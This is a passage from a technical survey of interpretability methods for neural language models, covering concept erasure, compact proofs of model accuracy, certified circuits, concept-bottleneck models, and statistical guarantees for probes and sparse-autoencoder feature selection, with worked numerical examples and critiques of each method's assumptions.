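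In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use an autoencoder whose decoder receives the concept label, so the encoder doesn't need to store the concept. They assume that the concept and all the other content together determine the representation, that different combinations give different representations, and that the concept is independent of the other content. They prove, for discrete variables, that if the encoder's output is independent of the concept and the decoder reconstructs every input perfectly, the output keeps all the other content and no predictor can recover the concept from it.

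One of the theorem's conditions is that the code is independent of the concept, which is the erasure itself. The theorem adds that nothing else is lost. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not meet either of the theorem's conditions. The assumption about the concept also fails for biographies, where gender and profession are associated. Their method still did well there with BERT: a classifier predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reached about 61% profession accuracy with a method that also used profession labels. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, however, gender accuracy was still about 63% after erasure with Simai and colleagues' autoencoder.

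Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call the nonlinear problem largely open. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that any practical method that solves it will also destroy other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain a concept in encrypted form.

### Erasing a trace and removing knowledge

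LEACE's guarantee covers one distribution of texts, one representation and linear predictors. It does not mean that the edit has removed all information about the concept from the model. LEACE leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns when the researcher stops editing the activations. Even during the edit, later layers can reconstruct the concept, for instance from token positions that the edit does not cover.

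To limit this, Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so the method fits the edits in order, each on activations that the earlier edits have already changed. Removing part of speech this way raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older linear method, which also guarantees guardedness but makes larger changes, raised the loss to 3.24.

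They interpret this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded information about part of speech. But the edit also removes anything else stored along the same directions, and it may produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than predictions based only on token frequencies, which is hard to explain by the loss of part-of-speech information.

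How easily a concept can be read from a layer does not show how much the model uses it there. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, the effect was only mild before layer 8 and was largest at layer 11, even though linear probes read part of speech best in earlier layers.

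## Proofs that link an explanation to the model's output

Erasure experiments measure how much a model's output depends on a concept, but only on average over the texts that researchers try. A proof about the output can cover every input in a stated set. The simplest proof runs the model on all of those inputs, but this becomes infeasible as the set grows. An explanation of the model's internals can reduce the computation required.

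### From an explanation to a bound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea on a small task called Max-of-K. In the main version, the model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that moves information between positions. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and tested the method on another 604 models for other values of K. Four numbers give about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to compute the exact accuracy and compare it with the bounds.

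Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$, the verifier, which takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem that, for any weights $M'$ this architecture could have,

$$C(M') \le \text{accuracy of } M'$$

where every input is equally likely. Running $C$ on a trained model therefore gives an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. A mistaken explanation can't make this bound false, because the theorem holds for all weights. It can only make the bound low, since the verifier assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run $C$.

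They found that the models solve the task in two steps. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. If the input contains 40 and 31, for example, 40 gets almost 70,000 times as much weight as 31.

The first shortcut is to check only "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. Take the input (5, 20, 40, 31), whose correct answer is 40, and one wrong answer. Multiplying the wrong answer's lead over 40 by the total attention weight gives a sum with one term per position. Apart from small effects of order, each term depends only on the number at that position and the last number. Suppose the terms are 20 for 5, 30 for 20, −100 for 40 and 10 for 31. They add up to −40, so the wrong answer scores below 40. Replacing 5 with a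 second 20 makes the sequence pure and raises the sum to −30. If the wrong answer still scores below 40 after this change, it must also do so on the original input. Checking the pure sequences therefore covers all the others.

Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Shorter proofs can't cover every combination of three values, so they bound parts of the calculation separately, which can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one quantity is 0 or 10. A second is within 1 of 10 when the first is 0, and within 1 of 0 when the first is 10. Their sum is never below 9, but adding their separate minimums gives −1. If we move the second quantity's average in each case into the first, the first is always 10, what remains of the second is always within 1 of 0, and the bound is 9. The researchers combined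 tricks like this one into 100 shorter strategies, for a total of 102 with the cubic proof and the exhaustive check.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

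The last column shows how many numbers would still need to be measured to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation were correct. For the exhaustive check, this is 64 outputs for each of 16.8 million inputs. Proofs that used more of the explanation were generally shorter but guaranteed less. Among proofs of the same length, a better explanation improved the bound. Several strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number, and their bounds were higher for models in which this was closer to the truth.

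### Unexplained error

The explanation of attention is nearly complete. The largest singular value of the matrix that sets the attention weights is about 7,800, and the next largest is about 13. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the several matrices whose product forms this one, and assumed that the leftover parts combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the error became orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial.

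Worst-case reasoning gives weak guarantees here because unrelated errors usually cancel. Two random unit vectors with 32 entries typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.18, but a proof that doesn't compute the product has to allow for 1, and the excess multiplies with each further matrix. The same problem affects the model's direct path, which carries the last number straight to the output. A standard bound on the path's leftover part reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, whereas a bound that used more of the matrix's structure kept it at 63%.

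A language model has many more layers in which such errors can build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical behaviour, though this would give up certainty.

Other obstacles make the method hard to apply to language. These models had no multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that do much of the nonlinear computation in a language model. The researchers also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying. The theorem requires a known distribution of inputs with correct answers, which is easy to specify for the task of finding the largest of four numbers but not for ordinary text.

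Even so, the proofs give researchers a common scale for comparing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied networks trained on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both seemed valid. A proof based on each mechanism would show which gives the better bound for its length, but two incompatible mechanisms could both give good bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reflect many of the qualities philosophers look for in a scientific explanation, such as accuracy and simplicity. This judgement about the method's form does not show that it works on larger models.

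### Certified circuits

A proof can certify that part of a network behaves like the whole network near some chosen inputs, rather than bounding accuracy over all inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives such proofs for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all the other components at constant values and comparing its outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs.

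Consider a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and a circuit that keeps the first neuron and sets the second to zero. At $x = 0.9$, both give 0.9, so the circuit passes the usual test. At $x = 1.2$, the network gives 1.4 and the circuit gives 1.2. The first guarantee, input robustness, rules out such surprises by requiring

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a given distance of the chosen ones, where $f_C$ is the circuit and $f_G$ the network. With a distance of 0.3 around 0.9, this circuit satisfies the condition for $\delta = 0.2$ but not for $\delta = 0.1$.

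The second guarantee is patching robustness. The circuit's input stays at 0.9, while the components outside the circuit may take any values they reach on a range of other inputs. For inputs between 0.6 and 1.2, the second neuron ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the circuit's output can be off by up to 0.2. Using values that the components can reach addresses a common complaint that setting them to zero is arbitrary.

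Hadad and colleagues obtain both guarantees from a neural-network verifier, a program that checks whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Verifiers usually handle one network at a time, so they join a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the forbidden output is a difference above $\delta$ between their outputs. For patching robustness, the halves receive different inputs, and the copy takes the values of its missing components from the full network. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the possible outputs. It won't confirm a false claim, but it may fail to confirm a true one if the bounds are loose.

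The third guarantee, minimality, has several strengths. In an example from the paper, six components feed an output that computes their exclusive or:

$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad 0$$

The network's output is $x_2$, because the other terms cancel. The first three components also give $x_2$, and removing any one of them changes the result, so this circuit is locally minimal. But removing both copies of $x_1$ at once leaves the first component, which is correct on its own. The second and fourth components together are subset-minimal, because neither is correct alone. The first component alone is cardinally minimal, meaning no correct circuit has fewer components.

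A simple algorithm goes through the components one by one and removes each one if the circuit still passes the test without it. The result is subset-minimal if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. This doesn't hold in the example, where the first component passes alone but fails once we add the second. Hadad and colleagues prove that certifying input and patching robustness together avoids the problem under two conditions. The range of inputs for patching must include the range for input robustness, and any mixture of activations from two inputs must be possible for a single input.

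The second condition is very hard to meet. If one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and another $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each is active for some inputs, but they are never active together. Real networks have many such dependencies, so the theorem will rarely apply to them exactly.

The experiments used small image classifiers on four standard datasets, not language models. Of the circuits found by sampling, only 10–47% stayed within the tolerance over the whole region of inputs. Of those found with zero or mean patching, 33–63% stayed within it over the patching region. All the certified circuits stayed within the tolerance, because the algorithm removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still does. The circuits' size and the time needed to find them are more informative. On handwritten digits, an input-robust circuit had about 16 neurons on average and took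 about ten minutes to find, compared with 13 neurons and a third of a second for sampling. On a dataset of small photographs, finding an input-robust circuit took about 50 minutes.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models. Text poses a further problem because it consists of separate tokens. A region around a token's vector contains mostly vectors that correspond to no token, so a certificate for the region would cover many inputs that can never occur and still not apply to a change of wording. Like any test of a circuit's output, certification also doesn't show that only that circuit would pass.

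### Logits that split exactly

Another option is to build the model so that a useful equation always holds. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. Between its last layer and its output, the developers inserted an additive concept bottleneck, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of concept terms plus a residual. If concept $c$ has strength $s_c$ and direction $w_c$, and $r$ is the residual, the logit of token $y$ is

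$$\Big(\sum_c s_c w_c + r\Big)\cdot g(y) = \sum_c s_c\,(w_c\cdot g(y)) + r\cdot g(y)$$

where $g(y)$ is the token's unembedding. Each concept therefore makes an exact contribution to each logit.

For example, suppose the concept "sports" has the direction (2, 0) and strength 0.9, and "biography" has the direction (1, 2) and strength 0.5. With a residual of (0.1, −0.4), the activation is (2.4, 0.6). If the token "he" has the unembedding (1, 1), its logit is 3.0. Sports contributes 1.8, biography 1.5 and the residual −0.3. Setting the strength of sports to zero lowers the logit by exactly 1.8. The change in the token's probability also depends on the other logits.

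The equation holds whatever the concepts mean. Suppose the model learned from text in which most athletes were men, and the strength of "sports" is 0.9 for an article about a male footballer but 0.6 for an otherwise identical article about a woman. Sports then contributes 1.8 to "he" for the man and 1.2 for the woman. Both numbers correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the difference of 0.6 comes from gender, which the label doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues use the same pair of concepts to illustrate this problem, known as concept leakage. They therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns a variable's effect, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns its description, and the exact split supports only causal faithfulness.

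Exactness alone is also easy to achieve. An SAE trained on an ordinary model's final embeddings would split the model's logits just as exactly if we counted the reconstruction error as a residual. Steerling-8B adds training on labelled concepts. Its developers used an automated system to define over 33,000 concepts and label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2–16 times as much computing power.

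The equation covers edits at the bottleneck. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), steering Steerling-8B instead involves adding concept vectors to early layers. The later layers are nonlinear, so the exact contributions don't predict the effect of such an edit.

### Penalties and architecture

Barbiero and colleagues express interpretable properties of a model as symmetries, which require something to stay the same under certain changes. For instance, a change to the activation $z$ that leaves all the concept scores $c(z)$ the same should also leave the output $f(z)$ the same. They compare two ways of giving a model such a property. In this example, developers can encourage it by adding a penalty for violations to the training loss, or enforce it by computing the output from the concept scores alone.

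In controlled experiments, symmetries enforced through the loss held only approximately, and only on data like the training data, whereas symmetries built into the architecture held for all inputs. Suppose a trained model computes $c + 0.01u$, where $u$ is not a concept. If $u$ stays between −1 and 1 in the training data, it shifts the output by at most 0.01, and the penalty is tiny. On unusual text where $u$ reaches 100, the output shifts by 1. A model that computes its output from $c$ alone can't make this error.

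The property that matters for the "sports" example is harder to build in. Barbiero and colleagues require a concept's score to rise whenever a person would say that the concept is more present. In their survey of existing methods, every model trained on labelled concepts relies on the training loss to produce this property. They propose an architecture that derives a concept's direction from labelled examples, but doing this efficiently at scale remains an open problem. The direction also depends on the examples. If the texts that discuss sports more also mention men more, the direction may still include gender.

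Computing the output from concepts alone also makes predictions much less accurate. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts. Without a residual, perplexity (lower is better) was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding an unrestricted residual closed most of the gap, but reduced the average effect of changing a concept to about a third of what it had been. The logits of such a model can still be split exactly, but the concepts explain much less of the result.

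Their own design trains the concept part on its own loss and lets the residual correct that part's errors without influencing it. This design had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models and about twice the concept effect of the unrestricted version. When they switched the residual off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the model without one, so most of the improvement in prediction came from the residual, which has no labels.

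They also found that about 500 of Steerling-8B's labelled concepts accounted for nearly all the directions in which its predictions could change. This is a small fraction of the total, though still too many for a person to inspect. The analysis left out roughly 101,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, so it doesn't show how much of the full model's prediction depends on the labelled ones.

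### Bounding the details

Residuals and leftover errors would matter less if researchers could prove that they have little effect. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme to prove this using renormalisation, a set of methods from physics. For example, physicists can describe a magnet by replacing small blocks of atoms with single averaged units and calculating how the interactions between units change. As they repeat this, some influences grow and others shrink. A description of the magnet's large-scale behaviour can leave out those that shrink.

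For a neural network, the programme aims at guarantees of the form

$$|X(h + r) - X(h)| \le \epsilon$$

where $h$ is the simplified description, $X$ is a behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and $r$ is any possible change in the details that the description omits. If $X$ is $a + 0.01n$ and the omitted detail $n$ stays between −1 and 1, leaving it out changes $X$ by at most 0.01. But if a later neuron adds $100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n - 0.9)$, the detail has almost no effect until it exceeds 0.9, and at $n = 1$ it changes $X$ by about 10. Greenspan and colleagues list a similar failure, in which a feature shrinks as the description gets coarser but still affects large-scale behaviour.

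No such guarantee exists yet for a trained language model. The paper argues from physics and from existing theory, including results on infinitely wide networks, which behave much more simply than real models. It also notes that larger SAEs split a feature for scientists into features for individuals such as Einstein and Turing, much as physical descriptions separate at finer resolution. This splitting is weak evidence, because Dorrell's theorem implies that the SAE's loss alone can cause it.

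Greenspan and colleagues propose two tools but leave their development to future work. One is a toy model with a known hierarchy of features, which would show how features combine at different scales. The other is a general method, comparable to SAEs, for extracting features at a chosen level of detail from real models. They don't yet know which notion of scale suits a neural network, and they expect that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones. Although the title includes "worst-case", they consider a probabilistic guarantee reasonably achievable and a strict bound the ideal.

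Researchers can already test whether a set of details is negligible by changing the activations along the omitted directions and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. A large effect would refute a claimed bound, but small effects would support it only for the changes tested. In the example above, a test that never raised $n$ above 0.9 would miss the problem.

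## Statistical guarantees for probes and selected features

Most claims about representations are based on a sample of texts rather than a proof about the weights. Statistical guarantees limit how often such claims are wrong, if the researcher collected the sample correctly. They apply both to a probe for one concept and to a search through thousands of SAE features.

### What a probe's accuracy establishes

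To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and stores an activation $x$ for each. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe assigns the probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot x+b))}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy on some of the texts, usually with a penalty on large weights, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on the rest.

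Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for this held-out accuracy. If the $n$ test texts are independent draws from some distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured accuracy is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the probe's accuracy on the whole distribution. With 1,000 texts and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The test texts must play no part in choosing the probe. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best test score has to divide $\delta$ by 32, which widens the margin to 6.0 points.

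High held-out accuracy shows that a probe can predict the concept from the activations on the kind of text tested. Low accuracy shows less, because a different probe might succeed. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results depend on the penalty, the optimiser, the class balance and how researchers split the data.

### Control tasks and correlated concepts

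A flexible probe can also learn a task largely by memorising words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and applies it wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

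On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted the real part of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the randomly assigned one with 71.2%, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy on the real parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because words are easier to recognise from the first.

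Selectivity has no error rate, and its value depends on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control may be unnaturally easy for a probe that memorises, because "love" always has the same label in the control but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This score directly penalises complicated probes.

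Random labels also can't reveal a probe that relies on a different, correlated concept. If 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from activations that encode profession but not gender.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use other concepts even when the concept it is meant to detect is enough for perfect accuracy. Their theorem concerns the linear classifier with the widest margin, which logistic regression approaches on separable data as training continues. Suppose that activations have one entry for gender and one for profession. The women's activations are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the men's are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the gender entry separates the two groups with a margin of 1. The direction (1,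 1) separates them with a margin of 1.41, so the widest-margin probe gives gender and profession equal weight. Both probes classify all four activations correctly, but the widest-margin probe misclassifies a woman whose activation is (1, −2), while the gender-only probe does not.

Profession and gender are uncorrelated in this example. The theorem requires only that profession separate the examples closest to the gender-only probe's boundary, which here are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). When it does, methods such as INLP, which erase a concept by deleting a probe's direction, will also damage information about profession.

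Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part of speech much as Hewitt and Liang did. Others adapt the control to a shortcut they suspect the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC (defined below) for one model and 0.26 for the other.

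Checks for correlated concepts are less standard. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that researchers may assume too quickly that a probe has captured its target. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested each probe on all the other labelled concepts as well as its own. Its binary probes for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on the rest. This check can't detect a probe's reliance on an unlabelled concept.

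Another control is an untrained model, in which a method should find no learned concepts. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, don't use probes. They fine-tune a model on one altered sentence and measure which other sentences the change affects. The pattern of effects distinguished the "-er" in "teacher" from the "-er" in "taller" with a score of 0.89 in one trained model and 0.52 in an untrained copy (chance is 0.5).

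### Separation and confounding directions

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, developed a theory of probes for demographic attributes such as gender, but most of the mathematics applies to any binary concept. They assume that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$. If the class means differ by $\Delta$, the separation is

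$$s = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$$

This is the distance between the classes' average scores, in standard deviations, for the best linear probe. Hai and Li measure performance with the AUC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. The difference between two such scores is Gaussian with mean $s$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the best possible AUC is

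$$\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $a$. A separation of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a separation of 3 gives 0.98. Under these assumptions no nonlinear predictor can do better.

A confounding direction reduces the separation. Suppose the class means differ by 3 along the concept direction (1, 0), and every direction has noise with standard deviation 1. Formality, which is independent of the concept, adds further variation with standard deviation $\eta$ along (0.8, 0.6). The two directions have a cosine similarity, or overlap, of $\rho = 0.8$. Hai and Li derive the AUC of the optimal probe and of a probe along the concept direction:

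$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\frac{\rho^2\eta^2}{1+\eta^2}}\right), \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho^2\eta^2)}}\right)$$

| Standard deviation of formality | AUC of the optimal probe | AUC of the probe along the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 0.793 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.604 |
| Limit as it grows | 0.898 | 0.5 |

The optimal probe turns towards (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to formality, so formality no longer affects its score. Along that direction the class means are still 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 apart, which gives the limit of 0.898. The probe along the concept direction also picks up 0.8 times the variation in formality, which eventually becomes much larger than the difference between the classes. The optimal probe ends up 53 degrees from the concept direction, so an accurate probe's weights can be a poor estimate of that direction.

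In simulations, trained probes came within 0.005 of the optimal formula. But formality is independent of the label here, so the theory doesn't cover the correlated concepts that worried Kumar and colleagues. Hai and Li tested correlated concepts separately on real activations by making gender labels correlate with sentence type in the training data. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.8, the AUC on balanced test data fell from 0.70 to 0.62. The results at intermediate correlations were noisy because each came from a single resampling of the data.

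### How many examples a probe needs

Even the right kind of probe can fail because it has too few examples. Let $d_B$ be the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the relevant activations vary. Hai and Li prove that for any training method, there is a case in which the expected error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least a constant times $\sqrt{d_B/n}$. Keeping this excess below $\epsilon$ in every case therefore requires

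$$n \gtrsim \frac{d_B}{\epsilon^2}$$

so halving the permitted excess quadruples the number of examples. They estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 4–7 in six open models, far below the number of entries in an activation. With the constant set to one, a dimension of 6 and an excess of 5 percentage points give 2,400 examples. The constant they actually prove is about 0.0056, which reduces the requirement to less than one example. The theorem is therefore informative about growth but not about the number of examples to collect.

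The hardest case also has a separation of at most 1, which limits the AUC to at most 0.76 even with unlimited data. Hai and Li list $n \ge d_B/\epsilon^2$ as necessary for an AUC of at least $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ below 0.25, but this means an AUC above 0.75, which their hard case can barely reach. A well-separated concept may need far fewer examples.

By a matching upper bound, the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the probe's weights have a fixed size limit, so quadrupling the data would halve the bound. In the six models, quadrupling the data reduced the measured gap in AUC by only about 12%. Hai and Li explain that the probes had larger weights when trained on small samples, which breaks the bound's assumption. With a stronger penalty on the weights, the reduction was 33–40%.

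### When a weak result means little

Many texts with a given label contain no sign of the concept. Suppose that only 30% of sentences carry a gender marker such as "she", and that the others have no information about the label. Take one random sentence from each class. Both have a marker 9% of the time, exactly one has a marker 42% of the time, and neither does 49% of the time. With a large separation, a probe ranks the pair correctly whenever there is at least one marker and half the time otherwise. The best possible AUC is therefore

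$$0.09 + 0.42 + \frac{0.49}{2} = 0.755$$

and a nonlinear probe can't beat it. Hai and Li measured AUCs of 0.67–0.73 in this setting across the six models and four attributes. When every sentence carried a marker, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases, so it could not be used to rank the models.

A probe may also score near chance because the test set is too small. With 50 test sentences in each class and no real relationship between the probe's scores and the labels, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.058 around 0.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs an AUC above about 0.595. An AUC of 0.55 therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because a test this small could fail to detect it.

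That calculation assumes one held-out sample. Many researchers use cross-validation, which uses each example in turn for training and testing, so the scores are no longer independent of the labels. When Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, the nominal 5% test gave false detections 7–11% of the time. Treating five random splits of the same data as independent raised the rate to 22–37%. Increasing the assumed standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 reduced it to 2–4%.

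They also tested the assumption that unmarked sentences carry no information and found that it failed. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences distinguished stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in unmarked sentences, with AUCs of 0.69–0.87. They avoided this problem in their own experiments by giving unmarked sentences random labels. In ordinary text, where labels may follow stereotypes, the formula could be wrong.

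### False discoveries and knockoffs

A researcher who screens thousands of SAE features has to control errors across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction from the first section limits the chance of even one false hit, which often leaves few discoveries. A more permissive approach is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false hits among the selected features. With a 10% limit, false hits make up at most a tenth of the selected features on average over repeated studies.

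Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs, an existing statistical method for controlling the FDR, to SAEs. Let $z_j$ be the strength of feature $j$ in a text, $z_{-j}$ the strengths of all the other features, and $Y$ the text's label, such as positive or negative sentiment. In the standard theory, a feature counts as null if

$$Y \perp z_j \mid z_{-j}$$

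This means that someone who already knows all the other features learns nothing more about the label from $z_j$. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy $\tilde z_j$, its knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the features and knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
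3. Subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from that of the feature's weight to get $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. For a target rate $q$, find the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies the inequality below, and select every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

If a feature is null, neither it nor its knockoff is systematically more useful to the classifier, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many null features have large positive values. If 30 features have $W_j \ge 0.2$ and two have $W_j \le -0.2$, the estimated share of null features among those 30 is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%.

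The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the label, even if the features depend on one another. But the researcher must know the features' joint distribution well enough to generate valid knockoffs.

### What the selected features have in common

Enkhbayar applied an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, to 4,096 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and set a target rate of 10%. Of these, 129 passed the threshold of 0.158.

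The study describes these 129 features as real. Its method doesn't support its conclusion that the other 75% of the 512 carry no relevant signal, because a feature can miss the threshold when its signal is weak or the sample is small. The 10% FDR limit applies to the average proportion of false selections over repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false, contrary to what the study suggests. The study used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the list would change with new knockoffs.

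The paper also reports that the selected features' average $W_j$ was 5.4 times the average size of the other features' $W_j$. Some difference is inevitable because the features were selected for their high $W_j$. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the training data, so it doesn't show how well the features predict sentiment in new sentences.

Whether the 10% limit holds depends on the knockoffs. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and approximately the same covariances as the features. A Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero, but SAE features are zero in many texts. The feature with the third-highest $W_j$ was active in only 5% of inputs.

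Matching covariances may not be enough to prevent false discoveries. Suppose feature 2 is active exactly when feature 1 exceeds some level, and sentiment depends on whether feature 1 exceeds that level. Feature 2 is then null, because feature 1 already determines it. But logistic regression can't apply a threshold to feature 1, so it will give feature 2 a large weight. A valid knockoff of feature 2 would have to be identical to it, so it would be equally likely to receive that weight. A Gaussian knockoff copies only the linear relationship between the two features, so feature 2 will probably receive more weight than its knockoff and be counted as a discovery. Testing the whole procedure on artificial labels with a known set of relevant features would show how often this happens, but the study includes no such test.

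Even with perfect knockoffs, a feature would count as "real" only if it added information about the outcome beyond what the other included features provide. If two features are exact duplicates, both are null, because each adds nothing once the other is known. The result also depends on which features the researcher includes. A feature for long reviews might predict sentiment only because long reviews often contain the word "superb". If the feature for "superb" is among the 512, the feature for length is null, but if it is one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out, the feature for length counts as a true discovery.

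A feature can also pass the test without recovering a concept. For example, a feature that mixes sentiment with formality can improve the prediction of sentiment, which makes it a correct discovery, even though it corresponds to neither concept. Features computed from a randomly initialised model may pass too, since probes can predict sentiment even from such a model.

### From prediction to causal use

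The labels in Enkhbayar's study describe the texts, not the model's behaviour, and he acknowledges that selection doesn't imply causal importance. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that this is true even when the label is the model's own output. Suppose that the second entry of the activation, $x_2$, is 0 for every prompt in a dataset. A model that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_1 + 5x_2$ then give the same outputs on this dataset, but adding 1 to $x_2$ changes only the second model's output. No correlation, probe or knockoff statistic computed from these activations and outputs could distinguish the two models.

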